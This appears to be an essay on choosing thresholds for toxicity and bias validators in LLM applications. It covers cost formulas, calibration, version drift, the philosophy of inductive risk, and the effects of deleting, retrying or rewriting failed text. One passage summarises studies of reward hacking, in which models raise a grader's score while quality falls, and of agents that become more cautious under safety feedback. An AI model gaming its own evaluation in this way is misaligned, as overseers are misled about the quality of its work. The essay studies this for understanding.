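The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to value rudeness in pounds. If the bank thinks sending a rude reply is four times as bad as withholding a polite one, its threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the reply that scored 0.3 fails. At a score of exactly 0.2, sending the reply and withholding it have the same expected harm.

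| Threshold | Costs that would justify it | Cost of passing 100 texts with this score | Cost of failing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A false negative is four times as bad as a false positive | 20 × 4 = 80 | 80 × 1 = 80 |
| 0.5 | The two errors are equally bad | 50 × 1 = 50 | 50 × 1 = 50 |
| 0.9 | A false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative | 90 × 1 = 90 | 10 × 9 = 90 |

The sample code for Bias Check uses a threshold of 0.9. Taken at face value, this means letting nine biased texts through is no worse than wrongly failing one fair text. That could be sensible, since a fail in the sample code raises an error and interrupts the program. It is also possible that nobody weighed the two errors against each other.

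In *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) calculate which losses would justify the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. They caution that the result is a reconstruction of values that would support the cutoff if someone held them, and that the scientists who use it may have had quite different reasons. The same caution applies to the threshold in an ethics validator.

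Their version of the formula also includes the losses from correct verdicts, so the threshold depends on how much worse each error is than judging the same text correctly. In medicine, little is lost by failing to diagnose a disease that has no treatment. Similarly, catching a rude reply is worth less if the bank has nothing better to send. A customer whose card has been stolen may prefer a curt answer to none, so the bank should set a higher threshold if its software can only block replies than if it can quickly get a new reply.

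The formula doesn't specify whose harm to count. Rude replies bring the bank complaints and bad publicity, while wrongly withholding a reply mainly harms the customer who needed it. A bank that counts only harm to itself will choose a lower threshold than one that also counts harm to its customers.

### When the score is not a calibrated probability

All of this assumes that p is a calibrated probability. In the earlier example of a product where toxic comments are rare, a text scoring 0.9 had odds of only 9 to 49 of being toxic, a probability of about 16%. Suppose a developer picks a threshold of 0.9 to treat a wrongful fail as nine times as bad as a wrongful pass. Failing a text that scores 0.9 makes sense only if a wrongful pass is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a wrongful fail (49/9). Because the score is uncalibrated, failing texts at this threshold amounts to treating a wrongful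 pass as the worse error, the opposite of what the developer intended.

Kaivanto and Steel use tuberculosis to show how base rates affect the best threshold. They imagine using the same rather weak test in different countries and assume everywhere that missing a case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, so only the disease's prevalence differs. In the United States, with 5 cases per 10,000 people, the best threshold would wrongly flag about 2% of healthy people. In Lusaka province in Zambia, with 87 cases per 10,000, the best threshold would wrongly flag 78%.

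Developers can also make some errors count more than others when they train a classifier, before anybody sets a threshold. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce a total penalty for errors on the labelled examples. Suppose the developer makes each toxic example count four times as much as each harmless one. A text with a 20% chance of being toxic has odds of 1 to 4, which the weighting turns into 4 to 4, so the classifier should score it at 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 on this classifier therefore has the same effect as 0.2 on a calibrated one. If the bank doesn't know about the weighting and sets the threshold to 0.2 because it considers a wrongful pass four times as bad as a wrongful fail, the adjustment is made twice, and a wrongful pass is treated as 16 times as bad. Equal weights are also a judgment, that a missed threat and a wrongly flagged compliment are equally bad.

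The formula takes on a different meaning if the score is the share of readers who object. Suppose a forum's check predicts that 30% of readers will find a post offensive. Passing the post would offend those readers, and failing it would deprive the other 70% of a post they would accept. The owner can still compare 0.3 × (the harm of offending a reader) with 0.7 × (the harm of withholding an acceptable post from a reader), but neither choice is a mistake about the post. With a threshold of 0.2, the check blocks any post that it predicts at least one reader in five will find offensive. Choosing that number means deciding how much weight to give a minority's objections, and no test of the classifier's accuracy could show whether the choice was right.

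### Two defaults for one validator

Guardrails AI says on its page for the Toxic Language validator that it set the default threshold to 0.5 because this value "worked best" in its experiments. In an official walkthrough of the same validator, it gives the default as 0.25.

If both thresholds applied to the same calibrated score, the company would be weighing the errors inconsistently. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, while 0.25 implies that a wrongful pass is three times as bad as a wrongful fail. But the validator's page names toxic-bert as the model, and the walkthrough names unbiased-toxic-roberta. A threshold of 0.25 on one model might fail nearly the same texts as 0.5 on the other, or it might fail many more. The walkthrough may describe a different version of the validator. A developer who reads only one of the documents would not know that they differ.

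A threshold can only have "worked best" by some measure. If the company counted errors of both kinds and chose the threshold with the fewest, it treated them as equally bad. If it chose the threshold whose verdicts looked most reasonable, it relied on the judgment of whoever reviewed them. The page links to a log of the experiments but doesn't itself name a measure. It encourages developers to try other values for their own use, which is good advice, but to follow it they need some idea of how harmful each kind of error would be.

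The validator also applies a single threshold to several different judgments. The model scores each text for seven labels, including threat, insult, obscenity and sexually explicit content, and the text fails if any score is above the threshold. A missed death threat is surely worse than a missed swear word, so with calibrated scores the bank would want a lower threshold for threats, but the validator allows only one setting.

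By default, the validator checks each sentence separately, so longer replies have more chances to fail. Suppose the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences and these errors are independent. A harmless ten-sentence reply then has nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one flagged sentence (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A developer weighing the drawbacks of withholding whole replies would have to take this into account.

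The default action is `noop`, whereas the page's example uses `exception`. Both use a threshold of 0.5, even though a false positive only adds a line to a log under `noop` but stops a customer from getting an answer under `exception`.

### A threshold with a stated reason

Some developers document their choice of threshold better. flowxai's *bias* is a detector for an open library that checks the inputs and outputs of language models. According to its model card, the documentation published with the model, the threshold is 0.77 because that value gave the highest macro-F1, an average of F1 scores over categories, on a separate set of labelled examples. The card also reports an F1 of 0.982 at 0.77 and 0.981 at 0.5, so a developer can see that the choice between them barely affects F1.

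For other detectors in the same family, the threshold mattered a lot. Several had an F1 of zero at a threshold of 0.5 because even the texts they should have caught scored well below that. One detector's F1 rose from zero to 0.893 when flowxai changed only the threshold. A default of 0.5 can therefore make a working classifier look useless.

Choosing a threshold by its F1 score also involves a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, though less visibly. F1 is twice the number of texts correctly failed, divided by the number that failed plus the number that should have failed. Failing one more text, which has probability p of deserving it, adds on average 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1. With calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the F1 it achieves.

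For a classifier with an F1 of 0.98, that gives a threshold of 0.49, which implies that the two kinds of error are almost equally bad. For one with an F1 of 0.6, it gives 0.3, which implies that a wrongful pass is more than twice as bad as a wrongful fail. The implied weighting changes because the second classifier is less accurate, even though a biased text does just as much harm whichever classifier checks it. Unlike most, flowxai's card explains how the company found 0.77, but a developer still can't tell from it whether 0.77 suits the harm each kind of error would do in a particular product. The card also warns that the training examples were synthetic and that real text will differ.

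Sometimes no threshold works because the score measures something other than what is being checked. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study in which Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with people's judgments of political incivility. Across all thresholds, the best F1 was 0.33.

### How verdicts change when the threshold doesn't

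The same threshold can give different verdicts when the scoring model changes. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for testing whether language models produce toxic text, contains prompts with toxicity scores from Perspective. According to Hartmann and colleagues, when Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in another benchmark.

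Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded insults change. But it kept no public record of what changed between versions and gave users no way to stay on an old one. It announced updates in a discussion group but said it couldn't cover them all there. A forum that used the same threshold throughout could have become much more lenient without anyone there deciding that it should. The drop shows that a threshold such as 0.5 is incomplete without the version of the model that produced the scores, though it doesn't show which version was more accurate.

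Even compressing a model can change its verdicts. Developers often make detectors smaller and faster by storing their internal numbers less precisely, which is called quantisation. When flowxai applied the usual method to one of its detectors, 51 of 300 verdicts changed at the same threshold. It published a version with lighter compression that changed none of them, and states on the model card that a quantised model that answers differently is a different detector.

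A classifier's verdict can depend on chance. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) retrained a toxicity classifier 40 times, varying only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They kept the 35 classifiers whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from the original's and compared their verdicts on texts they hadn't been trained on. For 34% of the texts, at least two classifiers disagreed. In a second set of 18 equally accurate classifiers, the figure was 24%. Some of the conflicts were over texts that human raters had labelled unanimously, so the classifiers weren't just reproducing disagreement among people.

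Gomez and colleagues overstate the problem when they compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. The 34% includes every text on which even one of the 35 classifiers differed from the others, so training more classifiers would tend to raise it. On a typical disputed text, about six in seven of the classifiers agreed. A more useful figure for a developer is that two classifiers chosen at random disagreed on 8.4% of texts. The texts came from datasets built to be difficult, so the rate on ordinary text is probably lower. Still, if 8% of the bank's verdicts would have been different with another random seed, the bank can't justify those verdicts by its classifier's accuracy, since a classifier trained with the other seed would have been just as accurate.

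These were small classifiers of a kind that guard models have partly replaced. A single language model can also give different answers to the same question. The models in the tweet-labelling study by Reiter and colleagues did so occasionally when they repeated a task and more often when its design changed, though labelling tweets is only a rough guide to how guard models behave. The evidence on rewording is more direct. *Guarding the Meaning* trained Llama Guard models to respond consistently to paraphrases, which would have been unnecessary if they already did. Neither study measures how often a current guard model changes its verdict on identical text. A developer can measure this by running a few hundred replies through the check twice, adding paraphrases, and counting the verdicts that change.

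Some guard models return only VIOLATION or SAFE, with no score, so the developer has no threshold to set. The balance between false alarms and missed violations then depends on the model's training and the wording of the policy. A developer who adds "if in doubt, answer VIOLATION" to the policy has in effect lowered the threshold, but the change doesn't appear as a number in the configuration.

### Vaccines for children and monkeys

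Philosophers of science have debated since the mid-twentieth century whether anyone can set a threshold for evidence without making a value judgment. The debate concerns inductive risk, the risk of acting on a wrong conclusion.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known version of the argument. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on "how serious a mistake would be", which is an ethical matter. We would demand very high confidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis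 that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a vet wants to know whether to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be strong enough to justify vaccinating the monkey but not the child. A scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would then give one of them the wrong answer. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against the harm a mistake would do.

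Jeffrey didn't think people could avoid choosing. Someone who wants to skate on a frozen lake can't arrange to "fall in only part way in case the ice breaks". The skater has to combine the probability that the ice will hold with the value of an afternoon's skating and the unpleasantness of a soaking. The same kind of calculation produced the cost formula for thresholds. Jeffrey disagreed with Rudner about whether the scientist should make this calculation.

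His argument seems to me stronger for validators than for science in general.

Toxic Language's makers don't know whether a developer will use it to protect children on a homework site or to check dialogue for a crime novelist, and no single default can suit both. By Jeffrey's reasoning, the makers should supply a well-calibrated score and leave the threshold to someone who knows the product. A default is convenient for developers who are just starting, but the homework site and the novelist have good reason to choose different thresholds.

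Rudner had already considered the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. That decision still involves a value judgment, one step earlier. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that this was one of the weightiest difficulties for his view, and that the difficulties might be fatal to it. Even so, he thought they wouldn't rescue the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

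Jeffrey's reply is harder to use in defence of a classifier. A scientist can perhaps hold a range of tentative opinions about a probability, but software has to return a single number, and its makers must choose the data and method that produce it. A developer who defines toxicity broadly, or combines three raters' answers by majority vote, changes the scores before the bank sees them, so the bank inherits these decisions even if it chooses its own threshold.

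Douglas (2000) similarly argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists risk error when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results, as well as when they accept a final hypothesis. Her examples come from laboratory studies of whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in animals. A looser standard of statistical significance produces more false alarms, and a stricter one misses more real harm. Douglas thought that scientists can't leave all the consequences for others to weigh, because the public and its representatives never see many of these choices. People also treat scientists' statements as authoritative, and scientists are responsible for the foreseeable effects of being wrong.

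Douglas argued that values can affect how much evidence a scientist requires, which she called an indirect role, but that a scientist can't treat wanting a chemical to be safe as evidence that it is. The same limit makes sense for validators. A forum may require a higher score before it removes political posts because it considers wrongly removing them especially harmful, but it may not lower the scores of posts it agrees with and then report that they are less toxic.

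Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* discusses an attempt by Johnson (2024) to apply these arguments to learning algorithms. Johnson's example is a program that detects people in images. We would tolerate more errors if it switched on an office light than if it helped a self-driving car avoid pedestrians. Johnson concludes that values are built into such programs even in principle. Sterkenburg thinks part of this reasoning is too quick, because the designers of learning algorithms also have reasons that concern only how well the algorithms learn. But he agrees that putting those reasons into practice inevitably involves other value judgments. This disagreement matters fairly little for the threshold of an ethical check, because a developer can use statistical reasoning to make scores more accurate, but the bank can't use it to work out how bad it is to insult a customer.

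### The case against using values to set thresholds

Some dispute that inductive risk brings social values into science. *Inductive risk* (2022) takes the middle position that an ideal scientist could avoid such value judgments but should sometimes make them. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend the value-free ideal more fully. They argue that scientists should set evidential thresholds by scientific standards alone, and that using social values would make the results worse.

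Uygun Tunç and Tunç begin by denying that scientific thresholds are arbitrary. Researchers settle them in advance and share them across a field. Psychologists and economists with opposing political views all use 0.05. Particle physicists use a far stricter threshold, but they attribute this to differences that scientific reasons are enough to justify, such as sample sizes and the expected proportion of true hypotheses. Nobody can show that 0.05 is exactly the right threshold, but nobody can derive an exact threshold from social values either. If feminist values led researchers to relax the threshold to 0.09 in studies of whether a drug causes breast cancer, the researchers still couldn't use those values to justify counting 0.0899 as evidence but not 0.0901.

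The next objection is that values could push a threshold anywhere. If scientists relax their standards enough, they can find evidence for almost anything. As a warning, one group of researchers produced evidence that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. Anyone who supports Douglas's indirect role for values therefore has to say how far values may move a threshold. If scientific standards set the limit, those standards ultimately determine where the threshold can go. If there is no limit, values can determine the conclusion as surely as if scientists had counted them as evidence.

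The objection has some force against ethical checks. A forum owner who wanted to silence a group could set a very low threshold for removing posts that mention it and call this caution. The cost formula doesn't prevent such abuse, but it makes it easier to recognise. A threshold of 0.01 on a calibrated score is justified only if missing one toxic post is 99 times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one. If the owner won't defend that ratio in public, the threshold needs another explanation.

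Uygun Tunç and Tunç also distinguish deciding what the evidence supports from deciding what to do. A scientist may conclude that the data count against a hypothesis, while a manufacturer decides whether to sell a batch of products. They accept that social values belong in the manufacturer's decision. Governments sometimes have good reason to act on weak evidence, but that doesn't oblige scientists to regard it as strong. In the latest version of their paper, *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), they base their case on reliability. They argue that a scientific conclusion is justified because it comes from a procedure with controlled long-run error rates, and that freedom from social values is an ideal that guides scientists towards such procedures.

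Even if Uygun Tunç and Tunç are right about science, their argument doesn't show that a validator's threshold can be value-free. When the bank's check withholds a reply, its verdict triggers an action, much like the decision about the batch of products, so by their own distinction the harm done by each error is relevant. They and Rudner could agree about the bank's threshold and still disagree about laboratory science.

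Their argument is more persuasive when researchers use a toxicity classifier for measurement. If each research group chose a threshold to suit its own values, nobody could compare two language models' rates of toxic output across studies. A shared threshold allows that comparison, even if 0.5 is no better than 0.4. But researchers also need to use the same version of the classifier, as the rescored prompts showed.

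The distinction also affects what a developer can say about a failed text, because a threshold low enough to justify withholding a reply can be much too low to justify calling it rude. Suppose the bank sets a calibrated threshold of 0.2 because sending a rude reply is four times as bad as withholding a polite one. About four in five of the replies that score just above 0.2 are polite. Withholding them all may be the right policy, but an error message that called each one rude would be wrong about most of them.

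## What happens to text after it fails a check

When a reply fails a check, software can withhold it, delete part of it and send the rest, or have the model try again. The harm from a false positive depends heavily on which action the software takes, and an action that is safe after a format check can be harmful after an ethical one.

### Repairing a bracket and deleting a sentence

If a model writes `{"reply": "Your card is on its way."` and leaves off the closing brace, software can add it without changing the sentence the customer reads. Format repairs normally leave the message intact because the missing character isn't part of it. Occasionally, though, a repair hides a problem. If the model ran out of space halfway through a list of fees, closing the brackets produces valid JSON that contains only half the list.

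According to Guardrails AI, the Toxic Language validator removes each sentence that scores above the threshold and returns the others, or returns an empty string if the developer has set it to judge the whole text at once. Under `fix`, the customer gets the result. In the company's example of a failing text, this would remove a sentence calling the reader a stupid idiot and leave "Please look carefully."

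Suppose the bank's chatbot writes, "Messages that say 'Pay up, you idiot, or we'll hurt you' are a scam. Don't answer them." If the classifier flags the quoted threat and the software deletes that sentence, the customer receives only "Don't answer them." A summary for the complaints department might read, "The customer says a cashier called her a stupid idiot. She wants an apology." If the first sentence is deleted, the department won't know what to apologise for. Readers also can't see that a sentence is missing, as they could if the whole reply had been blocked.

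*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* gives some idea of what people would lose if flagged text were removed. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the web and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that simple filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guard models had flagged. They wanted to keep 76 sentences because they gave practical information, 54 because they expressed a political viewpoint, and 16 because they were first-person testimony. One filter had flagged a description of how people scrape a wart to examine it.

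These percentages are not false positive rates. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, and the students were judging text for training a model, not replies to a customer. Two readers is also a very small sample. The students' reasons are more informative than the percentages, because a toxicity score doesn't measure whether a sentence is useful.

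### Seven checks that each fail 2% of texts

Developers usually set thresholds one check at a time, but a text has to pass every check. Suppose the bank runs seven checks, each of which wrongly fails 2% of harmless replies, and their errors are independent. A harmless reply passes all seven with probability 0.98⁷, or about 0.87, so the checks together wrongly fail about 13% of harmless replies. To keep the total at 2%, each check could wrongly fail only about 0.3%.

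Real checks are unlikely to be independent, and the total depends on how far their errors overlap.

| Where the seven checks make their errors | Harmless replies that fail at least one check |
|---|---|
| Never on the same reply | 14% |
| Independently | 13% |
| Half on a shared 1% of replies, half independently | 8% |
| Always on the same replies | 2% |

Independence is close to the worst case. When errors are rare, independent checks seldom make them on the same text, so nearly every error adds another affected text to the total.

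Checks with similar purposes overlap in their verdicts. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* measured how far three guard models agreed on 308,308 sentences, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, while Llama Guard scored 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. If two checks each wrongly failed 2% of texts and their errors overlapped at the 0.60 level, together they would wrongly fail about 2.8%, compared with almost 4% if their errors were independent. At 0.30, they would wrongly fail about 3.4%. But the study measured agreement on all verdicts, right and wrong, so the overlap in errors alone could be larger or smaller. The bank can measure its own total rate of wrongful failures by running all seven checks on a sample of replies that people have judged harmless.

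Overlap lowers the total because the errors are concentrated on certain texts. The same study examined sentences that at least one simple filter had already flagged. Among these, all three guard models flagged sentences mentioning transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people. Some of the flagged sentences may have been abusive. But when one guard model flags a sentence by mistake, a second is likely to make the same mistake, so a developer who treats their agreement as confirmation will be too confident.

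False flags add up further in long texts if a check reads them sentence by sentence. If each of the seven checks wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in 500, and the errors were independent, about half of fifty-sentence reports would contain a flagged sentence (1 − 0.998³⁵⁰). Deleting flagged sentences would remove less than one sentence from the average report, though possibly an important one. Blocking every report with a flagged sentence would withhold about half of them. In practice the errors would cluster, so a report on hate crime might have many flagged sentences and a report on mortgages none.

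### Asking again until the text passes

If the software uses `reask` to request new text repeatedly until a reply passes, it selects replies for passing the check, which is not quite the same as selecting them for politeness. Requesting new text still seems gentler than deletion, since the customer gets a complete reply.

Suppose that out of every 100 drafts, 60 are polite, 30 are openly rude and 10 are condescending in formal language. The check fails all the openly rude drafts and passes the rest. If the software keeps generating new drafts until one passes, 10 in every 70 replies sent will be condescending. The share of replies that are rude in either way falls from 40% to 14%, but the share that are condescending rises from 10% to 14%.

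The loop does more damage when the right answer tends to fail the check. A customer asks the chatbot to quote a threatening message she received so that she can send it to the police. Suppose 90 of every 100 drafts quote the message accurately, and the check fails 95% of those. The other 10 mention only "an upsetting message", and all of them pass. On average, 4.5 accurate drafts and 10 vague ones pass, so the customer has a 69% chance of getting a vague reply, up from 10% without the check.

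A developer could easily miss this. Researchers often look for damage by measuring a model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts real text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind proved that filtering a model's output can raise the loss per token (a word or part of a word) by at most:

ln(1/ε) / n

Here n is the length of the text in tokens, and ε is the smallest chance any text has of passing the filter. If a filter rejected 99% of texts about women actors, the loss on a 100-token text about them would rise by no more than 0.046. The DeepMind model's ordinary loss was about 2.4, so removing nearly all the texts on a subject would raise the loss by less than 2%.

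*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap between a score and the quality it was supposed to measure. In its experiments, GPT-3.5 graded and rewrote college application essays over five rounds. The model's grades rose well above those of human graders, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. But human grades for grammar and punctuation, the qualities closest to a format check, kept rising along with the model's. The problem was milder with GPT-4, and the gap was no longer significant when the grader and the writer had seen different numbers of earlier drafts.

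Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed a related method that generates several texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Adding candidates makes it likelier that the winner's score overstates its quality, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. As a result, true quality can rise at first and then fall while the score keeps rising. Their theorem establishes only that quality changes direction at most once, which also allows steady improvement, so it doesn't show that this pattern is "inevitable", as they claim. A validator that accepts the first passing text also selects less strongly for high scores than this method does, although a very strict threshold narrows the difference. Running several scoring models together helps, but according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026),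 earlier research found that it doesn't eliminate the problem.

Newer systems give the model more information than a fail result. *RAIL Guard* (2026) describes one that rewrites any text scoring below a threshold, using feedback about which qualities scored badly. This should waste fewer attempts, but it also gives the rewriting model more exact information about what the score rewards.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this sort of feedback on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. A second model predicted the consequences of each action, and the software returned risky actions for revision. On digital tasks, all four agents followed the safety rules better. GLM-5.3-Flash's safety score rose from 64 to 75, but its task completion fell from 86 to 77. Gemini 3.7 Flash's safety score rose less,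 and its task completion stayed the same. The feedback also multiplied token use on these tasks by about 6.3. On simulated household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose for one agent and fell for the other three.

Zhao and colleagues found that safety could improve even when they corrupted the predictions. Perhaps having to revise an action makes an agent more cautious, regardless of the feedback's content. If so, a better safety score after retries doesn't show that the agent understood what was wrong.

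### What a rewritten text keeps

The strongest evidence that rewriting can work comes from *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026), which used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 10,500 abusive Arabic posts without the abuse. Three native speakers assessed the rewrites of 300 posts, and El-Haj reports that the rewrites removed the abuse while largely preserving the original meaning. For example, "No, you are the dog, you pig" became "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner", which keeps the accusation but little of the anger. When a model refused or changed the meaning, El-Haj generated a new version and had a reviewer check it, so an unsupervised validator would probably do worse.

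Other studies found a trade-off. *Text Detoxification* (2025) reports that the systems that remove the most toxicity often change the meaning more, although its own method preserved meaning better than human rewriters did. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting text before a model trains on it makes the model much less toxic, with almost no loss of performance on other tasks. It also warns that heavy rewriting can weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity and make text sound like a template. A novelist or someone making a complaint may want to keep sarcasm that a bank might be happy to lose.

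### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Developers also apply ethical checks to a model's training text, where a false positive can affect what the model later writes. For years, many used Perspective both to remove toxic documents from that text and to grade the finished models.

Suppose Perspective flags 250 of 1,000 posts in some dialect, but only 50 of them are abusive. A developer removes all 250 and trains a model on the rest. The model then writes less of the kind of text Perspective flags, so it does better when Perspective grades it. The grade would have improved just as much if all 250 posts had been abusive, so the improvement doesn't show that 200 harmless posts were removed. Hartmann and colleagues' review of Perspective describes the same circularity in research on toxicity classifiers. Researchers trained classifiers on labels derived from Perspective's scores and then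 tested them against Perspective, so the classifiers did better by copying its mistakes.

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues used human raters as well as Perspective to evaluate models trained on web text that Perspective had filtered. They removed documents that scored above a toxicity threshold, and the strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. Perspective's scores for these models fell sharply, and the human raters agreed that the models had become less toxic. But after strong filtering, the raters judged most of the texts that Perspective still scored as very likely to be toxic to be harmless. About 30% of the most heavily filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

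Filtering also made the models worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially text about women and minority ethnic groups and tweets in African-American English. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, Perspective rated the filtered model's continuations as toxic more often for African-American English than for white-aligned English. Human raters found similar, low levels of toxicity for both, though from only 100 samples each. A developer relying on Perspective's scores would have seen a difference in toxicity between the dialects, but not that filtering had made the model worse at predicting African-American English.

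Some filters remove little text and affect different groups about equally. In *What Are They Filtering Out*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages that mention well-known people. Perspective removed only 0.11% to 0.13% of the sentences about each of four groups, divided by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. The study classified sentences by whom they mention, not by dialect, so its results for Perspective don't contradict the earlier finding about African-American English.

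### Whether to keep toxic text in training data

Removing toxic text also removes examples that a model could use to recognise toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering made models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text and deliberately added varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. They propose that when a model has seen few toxic examples, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of other concepts, so developers can't suppress toxicity without affecting those concepts too.

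| Treatment after training | Toxicity, clean data only | Toxicity, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. Toxic data made the untreated model worse but the treated models better, and weak steering caused little extra loss. The advantage began to shrink once toxic data exceeded roughly 10%. The models had about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading models have, and the scores again came from Perspective. This evidence for keeping toxic text therefore depends partly on the same tool whose use as a filter is in question.

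*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that removing every toxic sentence, about 3.4% of the total, from a small model's training text reduced measured bias significantly and performance slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance by a similar amount but bias by less, so removing toxic text in particular seems to have reduced bias. Rewriting the toxic sentences barely reduced bias, possibly because the rewriting model introduced biases of its own.

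The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues measured toxicity after further treatment, while the BabyLM study measured bias during training. Developers have a stronger reason to filter if they plan to release a model without further treatment. Neither study is large enough to settle what developers of leading models should do.

### What filters prevent

Most of these harms come from removing text, but unfiltered text harms people too. Hartmann and colleagues, who audited five moderation services, cite research linking online abuse to poorer mental health, the silencing of marginalised people and violence against them. They add that people who keep encountering hatred may stop trusting a platform and leave it. This research is about what people post, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots, but an insult from a bank's chatbot could presumably hurt as well.

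Filters can prevent much toxic output. Welbl and colleagues tested a retry loop that drew up to four texts and stopped when a classifier scored one below 0.01. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 on Perspective. The loop cut that share from 44% to 5% for ordinary prompts and from 87% to 31% for toxic ones. These gains are more convincing than if Perspective had been used for both filtering and grading, because the loop used a different classifier.

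The model in that test was trained on web text, with no later training to behave well. Current chatbots have had such training and probably insult people much less often, so the same filter would have less to prevent. It would still fail some harmless text, and that text would make up a larger share of its failures. The bank therefore can't use that test's results to justify its filter. It needs to know how many rude replies its own chatbot writes and how many of them the filter catches.

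## Should a validator report uncertainty or disagreement?

When Bias Check fails "Why do men think that movie was great?", the developer can't tell from that result whether the classifier was nearly certain or whether raters would all have agreed. A validator could return more than pass or fail, and what it should return depends on what people are uncertain about.

### The text, other people's opinions and what is right

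The chatbot might have written the question below a table of audience ratings broken down by sex, where "men" refers to a column, or it might have written it without any table. A classifier that receives only the sentence can't distinguish these cases, but a person who read the whole conversation probably could.

Even a developer who can see the conversation may not know how many people would call the question biased. Asking more people reduces this uncertainty. If 2 of 5 randomly chosen raters call it biased, the true share could plausibly be between 5% and 85%. If 40 of 100 do, it is probably between 30% and 50%.

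Suppose the developer knows that the share is exactly 40%. Ana, who called the question biased, could know this too and still be unsure whether it is unfair to generalise about men in this way. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Another thousand ratings would give her no reason to side with the 40% or the 60%. An argument or evidence that such questions encourage stereotypes might give her a reason, but raters who only tick a box provide neither.

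| Uncertainty about | Possible output for the question about men | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The text | "Unclear whether 'men' refers to survey results. Earlier messages needed." | The rest of the conversation |
| People's opinions | "About 40% of raters would call this biased (30% to 50%)." | More raters |
| What is right | "Unresolved: is it unfair to generalise about a sex without insulting it?" | Argument, and facts about the effects of such questions |

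The output for moral uncertainty contains no percentage. A classifier trained on labels could produce one, but it would be another estimate of what raters think.

### A score or a share of raters

The simplest change is to return the classifier's score, which Jeffrey's argument about the vaccine supports. But a score of 0.4 for the question about men could mean a 40% chance that everyone would call it biased, or that 40% of people would, and a calibration test may not distinguish the two. Suppose one rater labels each of 100 texts. If everyone would call 40 of the texts biased and no one would object to the other 60, about 40 get the label "biased". If 40% of people would object to each text, about 40 get the label too. A classifier that scored all 100 at 0.4 would look well calibrated in both cases, although people disagree only in the second.

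To report disagreement, a developer can train the classifier on the proportion of raters who chose each label. The classifier would then output, for example, "40% biased, 60% not biased". The HateXplain study tried this and also modelled 106 raters individually. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the results on posts that some raters had labelled "hateful" and others "offensive".

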